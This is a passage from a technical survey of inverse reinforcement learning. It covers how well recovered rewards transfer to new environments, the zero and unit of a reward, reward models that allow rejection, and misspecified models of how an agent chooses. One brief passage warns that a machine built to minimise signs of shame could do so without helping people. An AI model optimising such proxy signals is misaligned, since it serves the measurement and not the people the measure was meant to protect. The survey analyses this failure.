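where $|S|$ is the number of states. The third expert brings $|S|$ new unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly that number, watching the third expert would reveal nothing new about the reward, which means that the observer could already have predicted its behaviour. If the rank rises by more, at least one compatible reward leads to a worse policy in the new environment.

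They also apply the test to a change of discount factor. Two experts with different discount factors in one environment are enough to plan for any third discount factor, provided that some action can be done before or after any other without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. An action that leaves the agent where it is always qualifies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since moves on a bounded grid violate it at the edges and the transfer still worked in their simulation. They give an example with two actions to show that the result doesn't always hold without the condition.

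These theorems assume exactly known policies and transition probabilities. The accompanying simulations each had 400 states:

- On a windy grid, the wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction at each move. The wind is an exogenous variable, so the reward stays unidentified. After four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under a new distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.
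- In the model of a firm's investment, the experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The recovered reward predicted the optimal behaviour for shocks of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two, although the data did not identify the reward.

The investment result shows that a new environment can look very different and still require no new comparisons. Whether it requires them depends on which choices it makes available.

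### Planning with an average reward

Sometimes the test fails and no further experts are available, but someone still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli study this case, where the new environment may have different transition probabilities, a different discount factor, or a limit on some cost such as fuel. They group existing methods by how each handles the set of compatible rewards. Some use any compatible reward, which works if it happens to be a good one. Cautious methods choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the compatible rewards, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. Others minimise the average loss over the compatible rewards, weighting each reward $r$ by $w(r)$.

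Averaging has a convenient property. The loss of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$ is the value of the best policy minus the value of $\pi$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is linear in the reward. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as planning with a single reward, the weighted average

$$\bar r = \frac{\int w(r)\,r\,dr}{\int w(r)\,dr}$$

which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid when all the rewards in the chosen region have equal weight. The region has to be bounded, since the set of compatible rewards extends to infinity and has no average.

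The obvious region contains all rewards between −1 and 1. They show that this choice is biased, because it makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the expert. They construct regions that remove this bias for perfect optimisers and for both versions of the noisy-choice model. They also derive a formula for each region's centroid and prove that an algorithm can estimate it efficiently from recorded demonstrations. Their simulations illustrate how the resulting behaviour relates to the expert's.

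Even so, the result depends on the choice of region, which the data can't determine. In the two-state world with swapped controls, averaging compatible rewards also averages the gap between the values of B and A, and the planner goes to B only if the average gap exceeds 1/3. If the weights are spread evenly over gaps from −1 to 1, the average is 0 and the planner remains in A. If they are spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 2, the average is 1 and it goes to B. The agent's original behaviour is equally likely under all these gaps. An unbiased region is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but its centroid need not be the agent's reward.

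### When another player is part of the environment

In a game, an agent's environment changes whenever another player changes strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, October 2026) studies one-shot games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds according to the noisy-choice model. The leader knows its own reward and wants to learn the follower's.

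Suppose rangers guard the north of a park half the time, and a poacher with a noise level of 1 chooses between the north and the south. The south is worth 0 to the poacher. If the north is worth 4 when unguarded and −2 when guarded, it averages 1, and the poacher goes there 73% of the time. A second poacher, for whom the north is worth 2 when unguarded and 0 when guarded, has the same average and behaves identically. If the rangers start guarding the north every day, the first poacher goes there 12% of the time and the second 50%.

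Bergerault and colleagues judge a recovered reward by how much the leader loses when it plans with that reward instead of the true one, a criterion they call strategic identifiability. This doesn't require recovering the exact reward, but it can still be impossible from passive observation. They prove that in some games, if the leader sticks to a single strategy, no algorithm can guarantee with a probability above 1/2 that the loss falls below a certain positive level, whichever strategy the leader picks and however long it watches.

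In their remedy, the leader deliberately varies its strategy. After a warm-up phase, the algorithm repeatedly estimates the follower's reward from all the responses so far and picks the most informative strategy to play next. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the loss after $K$ further interactions is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that for some games no algorithm can achieve an expected loss below the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$. The warm-up the proof requires grows exponentially as the follower becomes less noisy, although the algorithm can run with a shorter one.

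In a simulated anti-poaching game with 50 random seeds, the active method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that had the advantage of observing play at a known equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues also tested the reward recovered from 1,600 poacher actions on other objectives for the rangers. The proofs and simulations do not cover games with several states, where a strategy also affects which situations arise later. The researchers list those games as an open problem.

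## Decisions that need the zero or the unit

The planners in the previous section failed because they had the wrong differences between rewards. A planner with all the differences in the right proportions can still go wrong if it has the wrong zero or unit. It needs the zero to decide when to stop and to judge whether its best option is good enough, and it needs the unit to weigh the reward against something measured in other units.

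### When to stop

Suppose an agent stands in a queue that never moves. Each step of waiting gives a reward of −1, leaving gives 0 from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting forever is worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, so the agent should leave. Now suppose a method recovers the reward for waiting as +1, which is 2 too high, while the planner still assigns 0 to leaving. Waiting forever then appears to be worth +10, so an agent that follows the plan never leaves.

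A shift cancels when every episode has the same length, but here the agent chooses the length, so a positive shift favours continuing and a negative one favours quitting. Changing the unit does not affect this choice, because zero times any factor is still zero.

The natural reply is to treat "after leaving" as another state and shift its reward too. Leaving then gives 2 per step forever, which is worth 20, while waiting is worth 10. The advantage of leaving is 10, as it was originally. So the decision requires only the difference in reward between waiting and having left, not a true zero. But the planner has to know the reward of the state after leaving on the recovered scale, and a record that stops when the episode ends may not include that state.

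We can infer the missing number from the agent's choices if the record includes its decisions to leave. With a noise level of 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent with the true rewards leaves 73% of the time at each step. If waiting gave +1 and leaving 0, it would leave less than 0.01% of the time. The method in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first learns how $Q$ varies between actions, which leaves an unknown offset in each state. It then sets the value of end states to zero and chooses the other offsets so that they vary coherently along the agent's route.

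Several popular imitation methods set the reward after an episode ends to zero, without estimating the other rewards relative to that zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequences for GAIL, where a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert. One common version rewards the learner with $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. In the paper's example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner can instead go back from 2 to 1 and repeat the first step before going to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, this detour gives less total reward only if the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last step. With a fully trained classifier, the first reward is about 63% of the last, so the learner gets more total reward by taking the detour.

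They also ran the method with the classifier fixed at 0.5, which gave the learner the same positive reward at every step. An episode of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward favours staying upright. The learner reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and outscored a program that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the expert's reward.

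The same bias made an agent fail completely at a task in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. When Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, the agent learned the task quickly.

A single learned reward for ending an episode is not always enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that some tasks can end in several ways, and only some of them count as success. Each kind of ending then needs its own reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes reward bias. In both tasks, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode early, but every step gives +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards longer episodes does well on the first and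 badly on the second.

Designers sometimes set the sign of the reward by hand. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, describe subtracting the highest possible reward from a robot's learned rewards, so that every step is penalized and the robot has a reason to finish. This is sensible when the only way to end an episode is to succeed, but on Hopper, where falling over ends the episode, it would encourage the agent to fall.

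#### Trips of different lengths

In route choice, the conditions under which adding a constant to every reward is harmless can be narrow. Tran and colleagues describe models in which a trip ends at its destination and later rewards are not discounted. Such a model makes sense only if the traveller is certain to arrive and no loop is infinitely attractive. Suppose one route has two road links with rewards of −2.5 each, and another has four links with −1 each. The totals are −5 and −4, so the second route is better. Subtracting 1 from every link changes the totals to −7 and −8 and reverses the choice. Adding 2 instead makes each link of the second route worth +1. If those links formed a loop, a driver could gain reward for ever by circling, and the model would have no solution. The effect of the shift also depends on how the map is drawn, since splitting one road into two links adds the constant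 twice.

Asking people which behaviour they prefer doesn't necessarily identify the zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) analyses the usual method, which assumes that people comparing two clips of equal length tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so it doesn't change the predicted preference. But it can change the best plan. In a grid where each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, changing that reward to +1 makes it best to avoid the goal. Researchers often force all episodes to have the same length, which removes the problem but also means the agent can't decide when to stop.

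Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Under this assumption, a shift that changes the best plan also changes the preferences, so the data can rule it out. This works only to the extent that people can recognise good decisions.

Potential shaping also causes trouble at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping an episode of $n$ steps leaves a term $\gamma^n P(s_n)$, which depends on where the episode ends. Suppose an agent can leave a hall by one exit for a reward of 3 or by another for 2. If the potential is 4 at the second exit and 0 elsewhere, shaping with $\gamma = 0.9$ adds $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ to the second and makes it look better. The same reply works here. If the agent stays in the exit state forever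 and the shaping continues, each later step adds $0.9 \times 4 - 4 = -0.4$, and the discounted sum of these terms is −3.6, which cancels the 3.6.

### Weighing the reward against other costs

In the three-state world, the true reward of C exceeded that of A by 6, but an observer who assumed half the true noise level recovered a difference of 3. Suppose a machine can put the agent in C instead of A for one step, with a penalty of 4 in the unit of the true reward. The true net gain is $6 - 4 = 2$, so the machine should act. With the recovered reward, the net gain is computed as $3 - 4 = -1$, so the machine does nothing. The error comes from the unit and not the zero, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

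Even the true reward has no natural exchange rate with litres of fuel or chances of injury, so someone has to choose a rate in any case. The problem then reduces to finding one number. Here the planner can double the recovered gain or halve the cost. The factor could come from two states whose rewards are known in the unit of the cost, or from a trade that leaves the agent indifferent, such as accepting a cost of exactly 6 to be in C rather than A.

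Money often provides such trades. If a driver's recovered reward falls by 0.5 for each minute of travel and by 2 for each pound of toll, a minute is worth 25 pence and an hour £15. Tran and colleagues allow this reading only if the analyst has normalised the scale and no unrecorded factor both affects the choice and varies with time or cost. For example, if toll roads are also safer, part of the apparent value of time may be the value of safety. The normalisation matters most when someone combines numbers from different models, because multiplying both numbers in one model by the same factor leaves the value of time unchanged.

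A unit that makes gains look too large can lead a planner to take risks that a safety penalty was meant to prevent. Suppose a shortcut gains 6 but carries a 5% chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 200. The expected penalty is 10, so the shortcut is a bad idea. If the recovered gain is 60 and the penalty is still 200, the planner takes it. Limiting the collision risk avoids this problem. A planner that picks the highest-reward plan among those with a collision risk below 1% makes the same choice whatever the unit of the reward, because the limit is a probability. However, it treats all risks below the limit alike, so it would accept a risk of 0.9% instead of 0.1% for the smallest gain.

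Tran and colleagues also warn against reading a legal prohibition as a large negative preference. If a driver never goes the wrong way down a one-way street, the rule belongs in the description of which moves are allowed. A penalty has to have some finite size, so a planner that later used it could break the rule for a large enough gain.

The scale of the reward also matters inside training methods. Scherer and colleagues use an objective that balances reward against departure from an earlier policy, with a temperature that sets their relative weight. Suppose the earlier policy chooses two actions equally often, one action is worth 2 more than the other, and the temperature is 1. The new policy then chooses the better action 88% of the time, but only 73% if the recovered reward halves that difference. Knox and colleagues note a similar effect when the loss function for learning a reward contains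 additional terms. Rescaling the reward can disturb those terms, but adjusting the assumed noise level does not.

### Adding up several people's rewards

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a park and a pool. Compared with staying at home, the park is worth 6 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the pool is worth 2 to Ann and 4 to Ben. These numbers are in a common unit, but rewards inferred separately for each person might not be. The table shows what happens to the sum and product of the two gains.

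| Rewards used | Sum: park | Sum: pool | Product: park | Product: pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Ann's halved | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 added to each of Ben's | 17 | 16 | 66 | 28 |

The sum favours the park, but halving Ann's rewards reverses this. Shifting Ben's rewards doesn't, because both options gain the same amount. A planner who maximises the sum therefore needs the ratio of the two units and neither zero. (If the options differed in how many people existed or counted, the zeros would matter too, for the same reason as with episodes of different lengths.)

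A person's own choices can reveal the exchange rate with fuel or tolls, but no choice that Ann makes for herself reveals how her unit compares with Ben's. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that observation cannot settle such comparisons. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and if Ann's utilities are halved, doubling her weight gives the same sum. Harsanyi thought people could still compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes.

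A planner can also adopt a convention, such as scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. For staying at home, the park and the pool, Ann then gets 0, 1 and 0.33, and Ben gets 0, 0.25 and 1, so the pool wins by 1.33 to 1.25. But if a circus worth 8 to Ben and nothing to Ann becomes available, Ben's scores for the park and the pool fall to 0.125 and 0.5. The park now wins with 1.125, against 1 for the circus and 0.83 for the pool, so adding the circus has changed the decision even though the planner doesn't choose it. Measuring everyone's gains in money avoids this, but gives more weight to rich people, to whom a pound usually matters less.

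John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem needs no common unit. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each person gets without an agreement, which here means staying at home. Halving Ann's gains halves both products, so the pool still has the larger one. But the solution does depend on the zeros, as the last row of the table shows. Observing how often each person chooses to stay at home could reveal them.

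Some policy questions don't require comparing the size of gains between people. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that researchers used to simulate a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol. The model predicted that most citizens would be better off. Counting them requires only the sign of each person's gain, but judging whether the winners gain more than the losers lose requires comparable units.

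### Whether any option is good enough

Suppose the recovered rewards for states A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. C is the best state, but the true rewards could be 10, 12 and 16 or −16, −14 and −10. If a true reward below zero is unacceptable, the planner should choose C in the first case and refuse all three states in the second. To decide, it needs to know where a true reward of zero falls on the recovered scale, but it doesn't need to know the unit.

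The remedy is again to treat the missing reference point as one more option. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers. These models usually learn from people's choices between two answers, which show which answer is better but not whether either is good. Rho and Lee let labellers reject all the answers, and they set the reward of rejection to zero. The standard for acceptance can vary by prompt. An answer's reward is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. If labellers who see a single answer accept it 60% of the time, its reward is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If they accept it 20% of the time, its reward is −1.39.

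This measurement works only if the training data keep the true share of rejections. If a researcher discards half of the rejections to balance the data, every estimated reward rises by $\log 2 = 0.69$, so an answer with a true reward of −0.5 gets an estimate of 0.19 and appears acceptable. The differences between answers stay correct, so a test that checks only their ranking would miss the error.

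Knowing the zero doesn't protect against noisy scores either. Best-of-N sampling, a common method, generates $N$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one, which gives a bad answer more chances to get a high score by mistake. In a test with 1,000 prompts, Rho and Lee found that the number of unacceptable answers the model scored above zero rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved.

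They therefore raise the threshold as $N$ grows. Let $F(r)$ be the share of answers with scores of at most $r$ on hard prompts, where good answers are rare. The threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

so that the best of $N$ answers is as likely to fail as a single answer was with a threshold of zero. If 95% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the chance that at least one of 16 passes is 56%. The corrected threshold brings it back to 5%. With two rounds of 16 samples and these thresholds, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The evidence comes from a small model that wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise took the place of human labellers. Real labellers may not follow the assumed choice model so neatly.

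*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also includes abstention among the options, but ranks it by rule. An attempted answer ranks above abstention if the supplied documents contain the answer, and below it otherwise. Applying the rules to 100 questions with six sets of documents each gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 had a clear winner. A system trained on such pairs can decline to answer whenever abstention has the highest score.

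The zero obtained this way is the value of a particular alternative. Labellers who could easily look up the answer elsewhere will reject more responses than those who couldn't. A company whose chatbot can pass difficult questions to a human agent should therefore ask labellers to choose between the chatbot's answer and waiting for the agent.

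## When the model of how the agent chooses is wrong

Treating rejection or quitting as one more option recovers its reward only if people choose it more often when it is better for them. Every result so far has assumed such a rule, whether perfect optimisation or noisy choice. If the assumed rule is wrong, the recovered reward can have the wrong spacing, or even the wrong sign, and still fit everything the agent did.

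Take someone who smokes on 73% of the occasions when they could. Under the noisy-choice model with $\lambda = 0.5$, smoking must then be better than not smoking by 0.5. Suppose a cigarette gives a pleasure of 3 now and does some harm later. Two quite different people would show this advantage:

| Explanation | Harm | Weight on anything after today | Advantage of smoking today | Advantage of smoking tomorrow, judged today |
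|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values smoking on balance | 2.5 | 1 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives in to temptation | 5 | 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 |

An observer can tell these two smokers apart by offering to lock tomorrow's cigarettes away, which usually only the second would accept. But a third smoker might value smoking on balance and still accept because of an exaggerated fear of illness. And if the second smoker accepts, the observer still has to decide whether the judgement made a day ahead or the one made with the cigarette in hand expresses what the smoker values.

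### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$.

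Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits. The proof takes one line: pick any $R$, and let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. In the three-state world, where the agent goes to A, B and C 14%, 23% and 63% of the time and the true rewards are 10, 12 and 16, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | Mapping to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximiser, $\lambda = 1$ | 0, 1, 3 for being in A, B, C | $R = 10 + 2r$ |
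| Noisy minimiser, $\lambda = -1$ | 0, −1, −3 for being in A, B, C | $R = 10 - 2r$ |
| Noisy maximiser of the immediate reward only, $\lambda = 1$ | 0, 0.5, 1.5 for moving to A, B, C | None |
| Indifferent: the same frequencies whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | None |

The minimiser follows the usual noisy-choice formula with a negative noise level, so it picks worse actions more often. It goes to C most of the time because C has the lowest of its rewards. A mapping from these rewards to the true ones exists, but its factor is −2, so it reverses every preference. A planner that maximised the minimiser's rewards of 0, −1 and −3 would keep an agent that starts in A there, for a true total of 20. Going to C and staying there would earn 26.

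The trade-off between unit and noise also holds for a negative factor. If $R$ and $\lambda$ both change sign, the choices stay the same in every environment. So Amin and Singh's experiments, which can determine the spacing for an agent known to optimise perfectly, would never show that an agent of unknown rationality was minimising.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much an observer could lose by acting on the wrong reward. Their "no free lunch" result adapts one by Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that see a corrupted reward. Suppose that under some reward $R$ the best policy earns 20 and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 12 loses 8 compared with the best. Under $-R$ the same policy earns −12 and the best earns 0, so it loses 12. For any policy, the two losses add up to 20, so one of them must be at least 10. Since behaviour rules out neither $R$ nor $-R$, any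 policy the observer picks could lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice. The result covers the worst case over all rewards and gives no probability for it.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the later conference version of the work, that this no-free-lunch result holds even when simple hypotheses get more weight, which is enough to weaken many others. An observer therefore can't dismiss the hypothesis that a person minimises a reversed reward just by preferring simple explanations, however absurd the hypothesis seems. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

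In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The indifferent pair needs only that description plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. Another absurd pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair also adds only a few lines of code to the description of the policy. Both pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

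Adding two minus signs to a program for the true pair gives a program for the reversed pair, the minimiser of $-R$. The two programs have almost the same length, so a preference for short programs can hardly distinguish them.

It is less certain that the absurd pairs are shorter than the true one. For a chess program, "maximise wins" may be the shortest way to describe its moves, and the indifferent pair would then have to contain that description and be slightly longer. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the absurd pairs are shorter for people, because a true account of a person has to record how large each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay for goods, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The two also cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and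 even within one person, so the policy alone would not settle them. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the proof about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong's results hold for languages in which simple operations, such as adding a minus sign or searching for the largest number, are short to write. That seems a fair requirement, since a language that made the true pair short would already have the answer built into it.

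### Which errors in the choice rule do harm

In practice, researchers pick one roughly correct rule, usually one of the three from the first section, instead of considering every planner, and hope the inferred reward is roughly correct too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from each rule are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They note that human data differ measurably from data simulated with these rules, so some error in the assumed rule is normal.

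| Assumed rule | What has to come out right | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Optimal policies | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Boltzmann-rational | Ranking of all policies | A wrong noise level, if positive |
| Maximum causal entropy | Ranking of all policies | A wrong noise level, if positive |
| Perfect optimiser | Optimal policies | None |

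Suppose the agent in the three-state world goes to C 60% of the time and to A and B 20% each, because it picks the best action 60% of the time and ignores how good the others are. An observer who assumes the noisy-choice model with $\lambda = 1$ recovers rewards of 0, 0 and 2.2. The best plan is still to go to C, since the observer always takes the most frequent action to be the best. But the spacing is wrong, because B looks no better than A. A planner using these rewards would choose a 25% chance of C, with A otherwise, over B for certain, although B's true reward is 12 and the gamble's true average is 11.5.

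The last row is strict because a perfect optimiser's behaviour shows only which actions are best. Suppose B and C are equally good and the agent always goes to C out of habit. An observer who expects the agent to use all its best actions concludes that C is better than B. Any other departure from the behaviour the observer expects also gives the wrong set of best actions.

All three rules also need the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Suppose the hiker's rewards for Camp, Slope and Summit are 1, 0 and 2, and an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when it is really 0.9. If the observer knows the noise level and that the reward depends only on the state, the recovered rewards are 0.36, 0 and 3.6. These reproduce every probability in the hiker's behaviour. But now let the hiker choose between one step at Camp and a gamble with a 25% chance of one step on the Summit and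 a 75% chance of one step on the Slope. Camp has the higher expected reward under the true rewards (1 against 0.5), while the gamble has the higher expected reward under the recovered ones (0.9 against 0.36).

People may not have a single discount factor. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy optimal choice assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, because a rational agent would do it at once or never. A model that allows her to give too much weight to the present never assigns a high probability to this. The smoker's temptation has the same form, and Steinhardt and Evans mention that researchers have used such time-inconsistency to explain addiction.

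An observer can also infer the wrong reward by misjudging what the agent knows. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Checking predictions may not expose such mistakes. If a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work correctly predicts their behavior 99% of the time.

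### How sensitive the reward is to small errors

These results count a recovered reward as either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong it is, which requires a distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how similarly two rewards rank policies. For example, the rewards 0, 1, 3 and 0, 100, 300 are far apart but rank all policies alike, while 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, −0.01, −0.03 are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

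They use a measure called STARC. For each reward $R$, take all the versions of it that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. Let $c(R)$ be the smallest of these, where the size $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Then divide by the size, so that the unit drops out, and compare:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

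A reward for which $c(R)$ is zero stays as it is. The distance is 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and its maximum is 1. In the three-state world, the recovered rewards 0, 1 and 3 are at distance 0 from the true ones. The distance is 0.19 for the rewards 0, 2 and 3, where B's reward is wrong relative to those of the other two states, and 1 for the reversed rewards.

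A choice rule is robust to some error at level $\epsilon$ if the recovered reward always stays within $\epsilon$ of the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no continuous rule, including both versions of the noisy-choice model, is robust to all small changes in behaviour at any level below 1. For example, a nearly indifferent agent with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 and $\lambda = 1$ goes to C 33.6% of the time. With the signs of the rewards reversed, it goes to C 33.1% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the sign of the recovered reward.

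This problem is less serious than it sounds. If the agent that goes to C 63% of the time went to A instead in half a percentage point of cases, C's recovered reward would fall only from 3 to about 2.9. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and that an observer could exclude these by requiring rewards to have a minimum size.

Their result on discount factors is harder to dismiss. In 2023 they assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies. The later analysis shows that with even the slightest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. These are still worst cases, and limits on the possible rewards can remove some of them, as with a changed discount factor. The same work cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human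 behaviour led to large errors in the reward but better models reduced them. Improving the choice rule is therefore worthwhile, even though no small remaining error has been proved harmless.

### Evidence about the planner

An observer needs normative assumptions to choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation of the policy can supply. In their example, someone at a spelling bee is asked to spell "normative", says "N, O, A", curses, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. This behaviour alone is consistent with wanting to misspell the word. If the observer assumes that people usually show regret when they have done worse than they wanted, the behaviour becomes evidence that the speller wanted to get it right.

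One such assumption can distinguish $R$ from $-R$ wherever people show regret. It also makes simplicity useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most blushes mean the same thing than that each has its own meaning. The assumption would count a smoker's regret as evidence for temptation, but smokers may express regret because their families expect it, so there are exceptions that behaviour alone won't identify. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against making the signs of regret the goal, since a machine built to minimise shame could do so without helping people avoid the mistakes that cause it.

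#### Known rewards

An observer who recovered rewards of 0, −1 and −3 for A, B and C can use the true rewards of A and C as anchors, which gives a slope of −2 from recovered to true reward. B's true reward of 12 lies on the same line, which suggests that the sign of the whole scale is wrong, not just the order of two states. If only the sign is in doubt, knowing that the agent prefers C to A is enough to determine it.

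When the rewards are a person's likes and dislikes, the known ones often come from asking the person, which assumes that people report what they value. The anchor must also be a reward that differs between the competing explanations. Both smokers in the table get a pleasure of 3 from a cigarette, so we can't distinguish them by learning that number.

#### Demonstrators known to be imperfect

Instead of specifying the planner in detail, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. They keep every reward under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within its bound, so adding demonstrators can only shrink this set.

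In the three-state world, the true rewards for A, B and C, scaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0, 1/3 and 1. The agent then averages 0.71 per step in the long run, which is 0.29 below the best policy. Under the reversed rewards of 1, 2/3 and 0, it averages 0.29 and falls short by 0.71. A declared bound of 0.3 on the shortfall keeps the true rewards and excludes the reversed ones, but it still allows B's reward to be anywhere from 31% of the way between A's and C's up to equal to C's. A bound of 0.75 would keep the reversed rewards too, and a bound of 0.2 would exclude the true ones.

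A constant reward always fits the demonstrations, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy believed to be much worse, such as acting at random. The baseline also fixes the sign of the reward. On the 0-to-1 scale, a random agent averages 0.44, below the demonstrator's 0.71, but under the reversed rewards it averages 0.56, above the demonstrator's 0.29.

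The researchers prove that several poor demonstrators can be enough if their records together cover the relevant choices and their bounds are tight enough. In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the recovered reward. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum entropy method that fitted all the data together, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, on arithmetic tool calls, a reward learned with a small language model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 75% of the time with five demonstrators. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

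The difficulty is that the bounds may be unknown. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance. In their tests, the simulated demonstrators were known to be competent at part of the task, but nobody knows this about the smoker. A tight bound, which places the smoker close to the best policy, assumes that they value smoking, while a loose bound leaves open whether they do.

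#### People's judgements of one another

People often infer each other's aims and agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this agreement is consistent with their theorem, which applies to people too, because people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

This makes the problem look easier to solve, because a machine could try to learn those assumptions from people's judgements about who is acting irrationally, but it would also learn their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people differed over the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions can also be too narrow. They examine an earlier method that inferred both biases and preferences with some success, and point out that it considered only six planners, none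 of them a minimiser. Even with so few planners, some of its conclusions took the form "either the noise is very high or the agent is naive about its own temptation".

Almost everyone would make the same inference about the spelling bee, and a machine that copied it would rarely be wrong. But a doctor and a tobacconist might watch the smoker for years and disagree about whether to take the cigarettes away.

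## How to test whether a recovered reward maps onto the true one

Researchers can test a method on a simulated agent because they choose the agent's reward and can measure how closely the method recovers it. They can't do this with a real person, such as a smoker, whose true reward is unknown. The measurement is difficult because many different reward functions count as correct, and a good measure has to score them all equally.

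### Two comparisons that mislead

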